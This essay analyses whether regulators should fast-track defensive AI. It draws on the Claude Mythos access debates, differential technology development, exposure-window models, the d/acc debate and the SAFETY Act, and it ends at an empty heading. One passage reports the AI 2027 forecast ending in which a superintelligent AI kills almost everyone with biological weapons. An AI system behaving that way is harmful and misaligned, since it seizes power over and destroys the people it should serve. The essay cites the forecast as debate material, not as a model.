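# Regulatory fast tracks for defensive and safety-enhancing AI

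## What a fast track for defensive AI would speed up

A regulatory fast track gives a defined class of products a quicker or less demanding route through any approval, licence, authorisation or access decision required before use. Drug regulators have long run fast tracks for urgently needed medicines. Governments could do the same for artificial intelligence (AI) built for defence or safety, in the hope that protections arrive before the dangers they address.

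Hospitals faced a barrier of this kind in spring 2026. Anthropic, a US AI company, kept its model Claude Mythos off general release because the model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. Through an arrangement called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave private access to a group of technology and security companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, so that they could repair critical software first. In *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, said healthcare appeared to be absent from the partner list and urged AI companies to include hospitals as soon as they could.

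A hospital security team in that position knows a tool exists that could find the holes in its systems, and has to assume that attackers will soon have something similar. Health-ISAC, the health sector's body for sharing threat information, projected in May that such tools would spread worldwide by late 2026 (*Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications*, 2026). The exposure window is the time between the arrival of a threat and the working deployment of a defence against it. Errol Weiss, Health-ISAC's chief security officer, told Digital Health Insights that people could die in a long outage.

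The wait ended for some hospitals when Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it would give access to about 150 more organisations, including some in healthcare. Each organisation first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Even the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the US government's civilian networks, waited until around June for full access and then had no clear White House guidance on how to use the model, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026).

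Health-ISAC itself warned that widening access too soon could lead to leaks, TechTarget reported. It cited the precedent of Cobalt Strike, a legitimate program from 2012 that simulates intrusions so defenders can test their networks. Attackers began using it too, and Health-ISAC, Microsoft and the program's owner did not make real headway against the abuse until 2023.

The gate also caused only part of the delay. Edathumparampil pointed to thin or negative margins, long procurement cycles and clinical systems that hospitals cannot easily take offline for an upgrade. A quicker decision by Anthropic would not have removed any of these obstacles.

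### Putting protection first

The case for giving such a hospital priority rests on differential technology development, the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it, so that protection arrives first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that bans are weak because somebody will probably develop any technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on destructive machines that copy themselves in the wild could end humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies develop, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted to promote vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and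 to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

He also saw that some developments help attack and defence equally, and he counted these as neutral for security unless they came from countries "we identify as responsible". That exception matters a lot for a model like Mythos, which is dual use, meaning it can be used for both protection and harm. Its skill at finding flaws helps whoever holds it, so the argument for speed depends on who gets the model and when.

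For two decades the idea circulated mostly within a small community. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs et al., 2022), a preprint, was the first attempt at a full academic treatment. It used low-emission energy as its model of a society managing the timing of its technologies. In their summary, Sandbrink and colleagues said they had considered other names, including "responsible innovation sequencing", but had kept something close to Bostrom's. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes the same proposal under a new name. Both versions favour defensive, safety and substitute technologies.

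Anders Sandberg, one of the co-authors, defines the classes in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*. A defensive technology lowers the danger from another technology without modifying it, as seat belts and crumple zones do for cars. A safety technology modifies the risky technology itself. His example is the permissive action link, a lock introduced in the 1960s to make nuclear weapons harder to misuse. A substitute technology delivers the same benefit at less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuel.

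AI can fall into any of the three categories. A scan that lets a hospital patch its software is defensive. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems well behaved by design, produces safety technology, and Sandberg puts tools for verifying compliance with rules in the same category. An AI system would be working on a substitute if it helped develop a non-viral way to vaccinate wild animals, in place of the self-spreading viruses that some researchers have proposed.

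The nuclear lock existed long before it provided much protection. Sandberg notes that installation lagged for many years after the order to fit it because the military resented it, and that the codes given to crews may have been all zeros.

Sandberg acknowledges that telling in advance whether a technology will help or hurt is a harder problem. In the 1960s Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks prediction is easier when the risk follows from a defining feature of the technology or when the technology improves in small steps, and hardest for general-purpose technologies, whose effects are many and indirect. Most of today's leading AI models are general-purpose, so the favoured class would have to be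 much narrower than "AI" for the idea to work.

The best examples of acceleration also had little to do with approvals. The price of solar modules fell by about 20 per cent with every doubling of the total shipped, which Sandberg attributes to persistent investment. A fast track affects a shorter period, between finishing a product and getting permission to use it. That period still matters because one mistaken refusal is enough to keep a product waiting, whereas a good technology needs only one willing funder, as Sandberg points out, even if all the others misjudge it.

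### The four parts of a fast track

Every fast track needs an eligibility test, meaning the criteria and procedure used to decide whether an applicant may use the quicker route. Applicants who pass receive some form of relief, such as an earlier place in the queue, a shorter application or a standing exemption. They must then meet ongoing conditions or lose that relief.

Anthropic's arrangements have all four, although no regulator designed them. The gate is Anthropic's refusal to give everyone its models' full cyber abilities. The company described Mythos 5, the successor to the first Mythos, as the same underlying model as its public Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas, so the gate controls restrictions on one model. The eligibility test is Anthropic's vetting of applicants. By late 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams could apply through the company's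 Cyber Verification Program. The relief is reduced safeguards or access to a Mythos model.

Glasswing participants at first had to sign nondisclosure agreements, but Becker's Hospital Review reported that Anthropic later let them share their findings with other organisations. This may matter to a hospital as much as its own access, because hospitals run other companies' software and depend on those companies to fix it. Brent Lamm, chief information officer of UNC Health in North Carolina, was counting on vendors to find the flaws and supply updates quickly.

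### The gates that exist

A fast track can save only the time that an existing approval process takes. The United States has no general approval requirement for AI, so there is often no time to save. A company can release a new model, and a start-up can sell a flaw-finding tool built on one, without asking any federal agency first.

The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, left that position formally intact. It set up a voluntary framework for early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities, and the same section disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise describes the order as stopping short of licensing. Just Security pointed out that the administration had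 little choice, because a compulsory permit would have needed either an existing statute, which the order does not invoke, or a new one from Congress.

What the country has instead is a handful of particular gates. Some are decades old and had other purposes.

| Gate | Who decides | Defensive AI it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Medical product approval | Food and Drug Administration | Vaccines, drugs and diagnostics developed with AI; diagnostic software that contains AI |
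| Export licensing | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | Encryption and dual-use security software going abroad; in June 2026, two Anthropic models |
| Federal purchasing authorisation (for cloud services, the FedRAMP programme) | The General Services Administration runs the programme; the agency that wants the service authorises its use | Cloud-based AI security tools for government networks |
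| Pre-release government access | The developer chooses whether to take part; the director of the National Security Agency designates the models | Models with advanced cyber capabilities, before outside defenders receive them |
| Developers' own access rules | The company, at times together with the government | The strongest models for cybersecurity and biology |

A fast track would not help a firm that needs none of these approvals. A security firm that sells an AI scanner to a hospital in its own state may be in that position, because it exports nothing, sells nothing to the government and its product is not a medical device.

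The hospital's original problem is in the last row, where a government has the least direct control. Officials can rewrite the rules for export licences, but to speed up a private company's decision about its own customers they have to persuade the company or legislate. The June order relies on persuasion. It provides for officials and developers to choose "trusted partners" together, organisations that receive a powerful model before the general public or instead of it. It also directs CISA to help operators such as rural hospitals get access to security tools. But the order lets the government examine a model for up to 30 days before those partners receive it, so a voluntary scheme meant to help defenders can also delay their access.

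Several critics think the official account understates what the government now controls. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, and Fable 5 came back only after 19 days (Atlantic Council, *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*). Later in June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June.

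This is a convincing account of what the largest developers face. OpenAI held back a launch because officials asked, and it had just watched what happened to a competitor. But this kind of gate is a poor basis for a fast track. The Atlantic Council analysis found no clear, public process for restricting a model. The administration finalised its voluntary framework in August, but it was still unpublished in October, so Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still asking which models it covers. Officials cannot offer defenders a faster review when there is no usual review time, and a hospital cannot show that it meets criteria it has never seen. The administration would have to publish its ordinary rules before it could create a fast track.

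Congress may yet require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would do so, and WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda in January (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). A fast track written into such a law would mostly spare defenders a delay that the law itself created. Defenders would be no faster than they are today, but everyone else would be slower. Since differential technology development is about relative timing, that could still count as a success. Anyone proposing such a fast track should say whether it is meant to make defences faster than they are now or only to exempt them from a new delay.

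### Subsidies, prizes and bans

Other policies, such as subsidies that pay for work in advance, pursue the same end. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software alongside a wider verification programme. Credits help only teams that can get the model, and permission to use it does little for a hospital that cannot afford to run it. The June order also includes a subsidy measure, an instruction to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities.

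A prize pays developers who succeed but doesn't change how their products reach the market. The US priority review voucher combines a prize with a fast track. A company earns the voucher by winning approval for a socially valuable drug, and can then sell it or use it to get faster review of a different drug.

A ban restricts the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's survey of past attempts suggests that bans hold when the necessary equipment is large and visible or when few people want the technology, and fail when the equipment is light and cheap and the technology is in demand. US export controls on encryption in the 1990s largely failed because code is so easy to copy and send. A fast track avoids that problem by leaving the dangerous technology alone, so it attempts only half of what Bostrom proposed. If the threat is already moving faster than any approval process, approving defences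 sooner will not slow it down.

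## When faster approval changes which technology arrives first

Before a defence can protect anyone, somebody must develop it, a regulator or company must approve it, and its users must install it. A fast track shortens only the approval stage. How much this helps depends on how long development and adoption take and on when the threat arrives.

Suppose that research on a defensive tool takes 12 months, review takes 6 and adoption takes 18. The tool is working at month 36. If the threat arrives at month 24, then

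exposure window = research + review + adoption − threat date = 12 + 6 + 18 − 24 = 12 months.

If the regulator cuts review to 2 months, the tool is working at month 32 and the window shrinks to 8 months. But some of that gain may spill over to attackers and bring the threat forward too, especially if the tool is dual use. If a quarter of the four-month gain spills over, the threat arrives a month earlier, at month 23, and the window is 9 months. In general, cutting review by c months shortens the window by c(1 − k) months, where k is the share of the gain that spills over.

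| Case | Defence working | Threat arrives | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fast track | Month 36 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Review cut to 2 months | Month 32 | Month 24 | 8 months |
| Same cut, a quarter spills over | Month 32 | Month 23 | 9 months |
| Same cut, all of it spills over | Month 32 | Month 20 | 12 months |
| No review at all, no spillover | Month 30 | Month 24 | 6 months |
| Review unchanged, adoption cut to 12 months | Month 30 | Month 24 | 6 months |

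The threat arrives first in every row of the table. The fast track would reverse the order only if the threat were due shortly before the defence. That means between months 32 and 36 if none of the speed-up spills over to the threat, and between months 33 and 36 if a quarter of it does. If the threat is due earlier, the fast track only shortens the time people are exposed.

The value of that reduction depends on the kind of danger. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) borrows Bostrom's distinction between state risks, which build up for as long as people stay in a vulnerable position, and step risks, which come all at once with a particular event. A hospital running unpatched software faces a state risk. If it has a 2 per cent chance of a serious break-in each month, its chance of at least one is about 22 per cent over 12 months and about 15 per cent over 8 months.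 A pathogen that somebody releases as soon as it can be made is closer to a step risk, and having the vaccine four months earlier does much less good unless it comes before the release.

A long window is also not necessarily very dangerous. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI capabilities can change faster than people can respond without widening the gap between capability and control, because existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour or the developer may hold back deployment. Few technologies arrive on a single date, either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) treats tools that help states build nuclear weapons in secret and tools that help others detect them as two changing quantities, and tracks the gap between them. It models AI-driven capabilities as an S-shaped curve that rises rapidly and then slows. On such a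 curve, four months matter a great deal while the threat is climbing but very little after it has levelled off.

### Where the months go

A fast track is worth having only if review accounts for a substantial share of the delay. In the example, review takes six of the 36 months, so even abolishing it would leave half the window open.

Some defences are late because too few people work on them. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) argues that papers revealing an attack tend to keep their prestige after the exploit is out of date, because other researchers regard them as discoveries about how AI systems behave. Researchers more often see defences as temporary repairs. If this draws talented people towards attacks, the delay occurs during research, and faster review won't shorten it.

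Adoption also has to keep pace. If hospitals can install the tool only in a maintenance period that begins at month 18, approval at month 14 leaves them waiting four months, and the window is still 12 months. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises the more basic problem that some organisations lag behind in security. Earlier work by Garfinkel and Dafoe found conditions that favour the defender when attackers and defenders both invest more. But that result is relevant only if companies spend the money, because a defender who invests nothing will be at a disadvantage against any attacker who invests.

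Air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light would make indoor air much safer, but little was happening to install them when Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain and a prominent advocate of accelerating defence, discussed them in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Buterin said that everyone who thinks about the problem in theory agrees these technologies matter. He blamed the lack of progress on the public's wish to stop thinking about disease after Covid, which a fast track cannot change.

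### Spillover

Spillover is the hardest of these quantities to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offence, sometimes in unpredictable ways. It cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it.

Copying alone cannot push spillover above 100 per cent. Even if attackers copy the tool on the day of its release, releasing it four months early helps them by four months at most. Spillover can exceed 100 per cent when the shorter review approves something that a longer review would have stopped or made safer. An attacker may then gain a capability that would otherwise have taken years to develop, while defenders gain only a few months.

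If attackers and defenders speed up equally, defenders may gain very little. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software vulnerabilities as a queue that grows as attackers discover them and shrinks as defenders repair them. Speeding up both sides fourfold leaves the typical number of open vulnerabilities unchanged, because that number depends on the ratio between the two rates. Vulnerabilities are found and fixed faster, but exploitation may be just as frequent. Speeding up only the attackers makes the backlog much larger, so defenders in this model have to use AI just to keep it from growing.

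In a 1955 essay quoted in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques were too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He allowed that secrecy around military technology might last half a decade. Clancy responds that several years of separation could be quite valuable if transformative AI is near. Several years would be enough in the example, where the whole window lasts 12 months.

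### Speeding up everything

Clancy also sets out an argument that faster science helps defenders even if nobody singles out defensive technology. The stock of scientific knowledge grows at a rate g each year. A share s of the capabilities that come out of it are safe, which Clancy treats as defensive, and a share o are offensive. Large organisations can use new capabilities at once, and everyone else has to wait T years until they become cheap enough. If only small groups attack, the ratio of defensive to offensive capabilities in use is

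s(1 + g)ᵀ / o.

The ratio rises with the growth rate, g. With a ten-year lag, raising growth from 2 to 4 per cent a year improves the ratio by about 21 per cent, because each year of the lag represents more progress that only the large organisations have. The ratio improves even if science produces far more offensive capabilities than defensive ones.

The result assumes that attackers are small groups. Clancy argues that most people do not want to hurt others, so a group planning mass murder struggles to recruit specialists, while vaccine makers can hire openly. That is plausible for terrorists but not for hostile governments. The ratio also counts all capabilities equally, though one very destructive weapon could matter more than a hundred useful defences. Finally, the result assumes that the lag stays the same length as science speeds up.

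AI may remove part of the lag. Clancy supposes that it gives small groups a fraction x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. With a misprint in the published formula corrected, the ratio becomes

s / (o[(1 − x)/(1 + g)ᵀ + x]).

Faster science helps less as x rises. The 21 per cent improvement falls to about 9 per cent when x is one half and disappears when x is 1. This is a good argument for giving defenders a powerful model before the public gets it, since a general release raises x.

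Even so, Clancy's own estimates suggest that general acceleration is a weak way to reduce the worst risks. Speeding up science by a year brings engineered pandemics forward by a year too. For the total risk of extinction to fall, the better science would have to reduce the annual risk by about 2 per cent. Clancy's rough estimate, based on what a year of science does for ordinary mortality, is 0.26 per cent. (Clancy still thinks faster science is very probably good, mainly because of its benefits for health and income.)

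The outlook improves if faster science also ends the danger sooner. In the earlier example, doubling the pace of every stage would bring the threat forward to month 12 and the defence to month 18, halving the window between them to six months. But hospitals would have to adopt the tool twice as fast, and faster science does not shorten their procurement cycles.

### Speed as a reward

Developers value speed, so a fast track might also change how they behave. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) study this in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, using an evolutionary model in which developers tend to copy whichever strategy is doing well. In each round of a technology race, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and keep its speed at 1, or skips them and moves at a higher speed s. The winner gets a large prize, but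 a developer that skips precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its gains.

In the model, individual and social interests conflict when the disaster risk, p, lies between 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), where s is how many times faster a developer moves by skipping precautions. If skipping them makes a developer 50 per cent faster, the range is 33 to 78 per cent. Above this range, developers choose safety out of self-interest. Below it, risk-taking is better for society as well as for developers.

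In their model, Han and colleagues let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow a rival that cuts corners or speed up one that does not. Penalties can slow unsafe developers, but under some conditions they amount to over-regulation and hold back innovation. In several scenarios, rewards made development both faster and safer without that side effect.

This is encouraging for fast tracks, because the reward in the model is speed. But the safe developers in the model reward precautions, and they can see what a rival did in the previous round. A fast track for defensive products rewards a type of product, whatever precautions its developer took, so a careless company could benefit from it by making a good vulnerability scanner.

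A modest reward can also backfire. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers divide their computing power between performance and safety, and the most capable developer is the most likely to win. A large enough subsidy for one developer reduces the risk of disaster to any desired level, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can afford to spend heavily on safety. But subsidising a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes the outcome less safe. Jensen and colleagues also find that narrowing the gap between developers' capabilities can encourage them to cut corners when better performance makes safety more expensive.

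Shortening a review by a few months acts as a modest subsidy. It should do little harm when the product is a stand-alone scanner or a vaccine, because neither helps its maker win a race to build more powerful AI. A fast track for general-purpose models from "safer" companies would be riskier because it would help those companies compete in that race.

### The dispute over defensive acceleration

In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin describes d/acc, his version of the idea, as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". This means building technologies that favour defence and do not depend on the right people being in charge.

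Barnett and Scher (2025), researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from AI, doubt that this can work. They argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that some emerging technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. Defence gets harder as the number of such technologies grows, because an attacker can choose the weakest point, while defence has to work in every domain where a failure would be catastrophic. If defences in five independent domains each had a 90 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all five held would be only 59 per cent. A fast track that made software much more secure would not improve defences against biological weapons.

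Buterin's best reply is in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027*, a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, has one ending in which a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI in this story becomes enormously powerful while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters.

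Buterin thinks biodefence can work in layers. Filtering the air might cut the transmission of an airborne disease by a factor of four, tests that immediately tell people they are infected by a factor of three, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. These effects multiply, so together they would cut transmission by a factor of 18. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Buterin had imagined a plague in which each case infects 18 others. With all three layers, each case would infect only one other person, and the epidemic would stop growing. A reduction this large requires nearly everyone to have the filters and act on the tests.

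He expects software to favour defence in the long run, because developers will be able to find the bugs in their code before they release it. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug-finder would find plenty of bugs to exploit. If he is right, the dangerous period in cybersecurity is a transition, which is when early access would help defenders most.

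Buterin also argues that defences do not have to be perfect. A high chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. This seems right for the AI in the scenario, but it is much less reassuring about terrorists, who may be satisfied with partial success.

His reply weakens the claim that biology must always favour the attacker, but it depends on demanding conditions, which he states. The leading AI must not control everyone's physical security, and it must not be able to hack all the defences at once or persuade people that they need none. People could already be installing many of the defences he lists, but mostly are not. Barnett and Scher have the stronger argument for the next few years, at least in biology. It is much harder to say who is right over a longer period.

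### Slowing the threat as well

The two sides are closer than this suggests, because both positions include a way to stop. They differ on what could make it safe to continue. Buterin accepts what he calls the most compelling objection to his original essay, that if superintelligence may be only about six years away, "we also have to slow down the bad". He would start with legal liability for harm. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. In one design, industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies approved their continued use every week. He considers both measures temporary, since a laptop may be able to do in five years what takes a supercomputer today. Barnett and Scher want an international "off switch" for AI, leading to a halt.

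In the window model, delaying the threat by four months is worth the same as bringing the defence forward by four months. But a delay helps every defence against that threat, including those still in the laboratory and those waiting for installation, while a fast track helps only those under review.

The window model leaves out another benefit of slowing down, which is that some side effects show up only with time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, start from the fact that people learn about a technology both by scaling it up and by waiting. In their model, scaling up is risky because it can't be reversed, while waiting delays the benefits. The company in charge may not bear all the harm it causes, and it may know more than the regulator.

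The regulator's best policy in this model is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the company may scale up by each date, which moves as new evidence comes in. Of all the policies Koh and Sanguanmoo consider, it gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself, given its current information. A company that goes more slowly keeps the option of stopping if bad news arrives, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well in that case. Among the policies with this guarantee, the cap is also the only one the regulator would still want to carry out later. The result still holds when society can reduce the danger over time, for instance through safety research or vaccines, and that reduction is a second reason to wait.

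Their regulator can enforce the cap on the only company that matters. With a rival outside its reach, slowing down at home may make things worse. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that domestic pacing rules can raise global risk by letting a follower draw level. It gives a formula for how long the follower takes to catch up:

catch-up time = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ.

Here G is the initial gap, a is the amount the follower closes each month through its own research, and δ is the share of the remaining gap that it closes each month by absorbing the leader's advances. If the follower would need 12 months on its own research alone and δ is 5 per cent, it catches up in 9.4 months. Cutting a by 10 per cent adds about 0.8 months, while cutting δ by 10 per cent adds about 0.2. Tighter secrecy at the leading companies would therefore delay the follower less in this case than a constraint on the follower's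 own research, which is usually much harder to impose.

Delay has other drawbacks. McAleese guesses that each extra year before superintelligence might reduce the risk from AI by about one percentage point, by giving alignment researchers longer to work, but other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could have removed accumulate in the meantime. Delaying a dual-use model can also hold back its defensive uses. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, defenders lost the models too.

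Speeding up defence can be enough when the threat is due only slightly earlier than the defence and most of the delay is in review. In the example, a two-month review with a quarter of the gain spilling over still leaves a nine-month window. Cutting adoption from 18 months to 12 would reduce the window to three months, and the defence would be ready in time only if the threat were delayed by that long. If adoption cannot go any faster, the threat would have to be delayed by nine months.

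## How to decide which AI systems qualify

The choice of which products get onto the fast track largely determines how much the speed-up also helps attackers. Officials could choose products by their stated purpose, their measured capability, the identity of their users, the conditions of use, or a judgement about their net effect on risk.

A good test case is a tool that finds software flaws and proves each one is real by writing a short program that exploits it. Software makers want these programs because they rule out false alarms and let engineers check that a repair works. But an attacker who obtains one can skip much of the work of an attack. The tool is dual use in the same way as Claude Mythos 5, which the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, warned could help criminals shut down hospitals.

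### Five possible bases

A system's stated purpose is the easiest criterion to apply. The applicant submits a product description, design documents and sales material, and an official with no technical training can check that they are consistent. The maker of the flaw-finding tool would write that it helps companies repair their own software. That would probably be true, but a thief could use the tool just as effectively.

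A defensive purpose also does not guarantee that a product works. In November 2024 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, took action against Evolv, which sells AI screening systems for detecting weapons. The FTC alleged that Evolv had made claims about detection that it could not support. The proposed settlement would ban such claims and let some schools cancel their contracts.

Test results are better evidence. The applicant submits them, and an independent laboratory repeats the tests on software that the tool's maker has never seen. The laboratory could count how many planted flaws the tool finds, how many of its proofs work and how many false alarms it raises. But a high score shows only that the tool is powerful, which could be a reason to refuse it. It would be more useful to measure how often the tool also writes a correct repair, since attackers have little use for repairs.

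Tests also cover a narrow tool more thoroughly than a general-purpose model. Just Security, comparing AI with drug approval, noted that scientists can test a single compound with a known formula, whereas a frontier model consists of billions of numerical parameters. Testers can easily miss some of what such a model can do.

Capability is more useful for deciding how strict the other requirements should be. *Asymmetry by Design*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS for giving defenders an advantage, describes three levels of access. Developers would promote low-risk capabilities widely, manage the distribution of medium-risk ones, and deny high-risk ones to everyone except selected defenders. A scanner that only reports suspicious code might belong in the first level, and one that writes reliable exploits in the third.

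Under an identity-based test, the applicant shows how it will confirm that its customers are real organisations responsible for the systems they want to protect. A developer can check this when a customer signs up, and a sector body such as Health-ISAC could vouch for hospitals. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the federal government vetted the first users of GPT-5.6, though OpenAI said it did not want this to become the long-term default. The June executive order also relies on identity but, as Just Security observed, never defines "trusted partner".

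A hospital's security team would easily pass an identity test for access to the flaw-finding tool, while a talented researcher working alone might not. But a thief can still steal the hospital's password, so IAPS would consider a defender's security maturity as well as its role. That should reduce leaks, but a rural hospital with two technicians may get the lowest score even though it may need the tool most.

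Conditions of use can deal with some of this. The applicant describes who can log in, which systems the tool may examine, where the proofs go and what records it keeps, and an auditor can inspect these arrangements. If the tool runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can enforce many of the conditions automatically, for example by making customers prove that they control a system before the tool scans it. If customers can download the tool, the developer mostly has to trust them to follow the conditions.

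Restricting a tool to servers that its user controls can fail to prevent harm, even when the restriction is well enforced. If a hospital uses the tool on its own server, an exploit that proves a flaw there will probably also work at other hospitals that run the same software. The developer therefore has to control who receives the exploit as well as where the tool runs. It could send the full exploit to the software's maker and give the hospital only a warning and a temporary fix.

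The last basis, net effect on risk, is what the government really cares about. The applicant would compare what is likely to happen with and without its product, and a panel of security experts with access to intelligence about attackers would check the comparison.

Suppose the tool finds 100 flaws in a year, 30 of which attackers would have found on their own. If software makers repair 80 and the proofs for the rest all leak, attackers can exploit 20 flaws instead of 30. If software makers repair only 60, the leak leaves attackers with 40, and the tool has made things worse. The break-even point is 70 repairs if the proofs are sure to leak, but any repairs are a gain if none do.

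In practice, nobody would know the figure of 30, and experts could argue about it for longer than the time the fast track would save. The answer also depends on how quickly other companies make repairs, which the tool's maker does not control. Still, a rough judgement of net effect is better than an exact answer to a less important question. Purpose, capability, identity and conditions are best used as evidence for that judgement, which should itself be simple.

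### The SAFETY Act of 2002

The United States has a detailed eligibility test for one class of defensive technology, anti-terrorism products, under the Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act (SAFETY Act). Congress passed the Act in November 2002 because it worried that companies would hold back life-saving products for fear of being sued by victims of a terrorist attack. The Act protects sellers of approved technologies from much of that liability. Companies can sell without this approval, so the Act neither creates a requirement for approval before sale nor speeds one up, but its eligibility rules are the fullest model available.

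The definition in the United States Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023) starts with purpose. It covers any product or service, including software, made, adapted "or procured for the specific purpose" of preventing or detecting terrorism or reducing the damage it does. The word "procured" means a product can qualify because of the buyer's purpose. A similar definition for AI could cover a general-purpose model when a hospital buys it to protect its network, without covering every other sale of that model.

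The secretary of homeland security then considers at least seven criteria:

1. Whether the federal government has already used the technology, or there is evidence that it is substantially useful and effective.
2. Whether it is available for immediate deployment.
3. Whether the seller faces extraordinarily large or unquantifiable liability to third parties.
4. Whether the technology would probably go undeployed without the Act's protections.
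5. How much risk the public would face if nobody deployed it.
6. What all the feasible scientific studies show about its ability to reduce harm substantially.
7. Whether it would be effective in helping to defend against terrorism.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Regulations Implementing the Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2006) let officials consider two more criteria: whether a federal, state or local authority has found the technology appropriate for the purpose, and anything else they think relevant. Officials can weigh the criteria differently from case to case, so they can approve a technology that fails one criterion or reject it for that failure.

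The fourth criterion is the most useful one for an AI fast track to copy, because it limits the relief to products that need it.

The criteria also have a serious gap, because none of the seven concerns what an attacker could do with the technology. Officials have to consider the risk to the public of not deploying it, but not the risk of deploying it. This omission hardly matters for a fence or a sniffer dog, but misuse is the main question for a tool that writes exploits, and an official could address it only through the catch-all.

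### Review, designation and certification

Applicants can consult the department before they apply. Officials have 30 days to say whether an application is complete and another 90 to decide. They can extend the second period by 45 days without giving a reason, so a decision can take up to 165 days, or longer if they ask for more information. They may rely on outside experts and independent laboratories, and they can move faster when a government agency already has experience with the technology.

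Such a test could easily defeat the purpose of a fast track. In the earlier example, the fast track saved four months of review. An applicant that first spent five and a half months proving its eligibility would finish later than if it had joined the ordinary queue. It would save time only if it could prove its eligibility while still developing the product.

The department has some quicker routes. It can issue a block designation for a type of technology that relies on established performance standards. Later sellers of that technology do not have to prove its technical merits again, and they get an answer within 60 days. A government agency that plans to buy a technology can also ask the department to pre-qualify it. The winning vendor then files a shorter application.

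Prototypes can receive a trial designation, which normally lasts no more than 36 months. The department can restrict where the seller deploys the prototype and can end the trial at any time. Such trials would suit AI tools well, because a few months of supervised use may show more about their effects than a longer review on paper.

Ordinary approval has two levels. One of these, designation, limits the seller's total liability for an attack to the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. It also rules out punitive damages and sends lawsuits to federal court. The department may not require more insurance than the seller can reasonably buy on the world market, or so much that the cost unreasonably distorts the product's price.

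Certification adds a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defence, which blocks claims such as defective design even if the customer was a private company. To be certified, the seller must provide safety and hazard analyses. Officials then review the whole design to establish that the product performs as intended, matches its specifications and is safe for its intended use. A victim can then defeat the presumption only with clear and convincing evidence that the seller knowingly deceived the department, so honest errors in the seller's evidence don't remove the defence.

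Two commenters on the regulations asked for an independent appeal. The department refused, partly because applicants can discuss problems with the evaluators during the review and partly because nobody needs the Act's protection to do business. The second reason would be much weaker for a fast track through a mandatory approval process, where a refusal could keep a product off the market for months.

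### How many technologies got through
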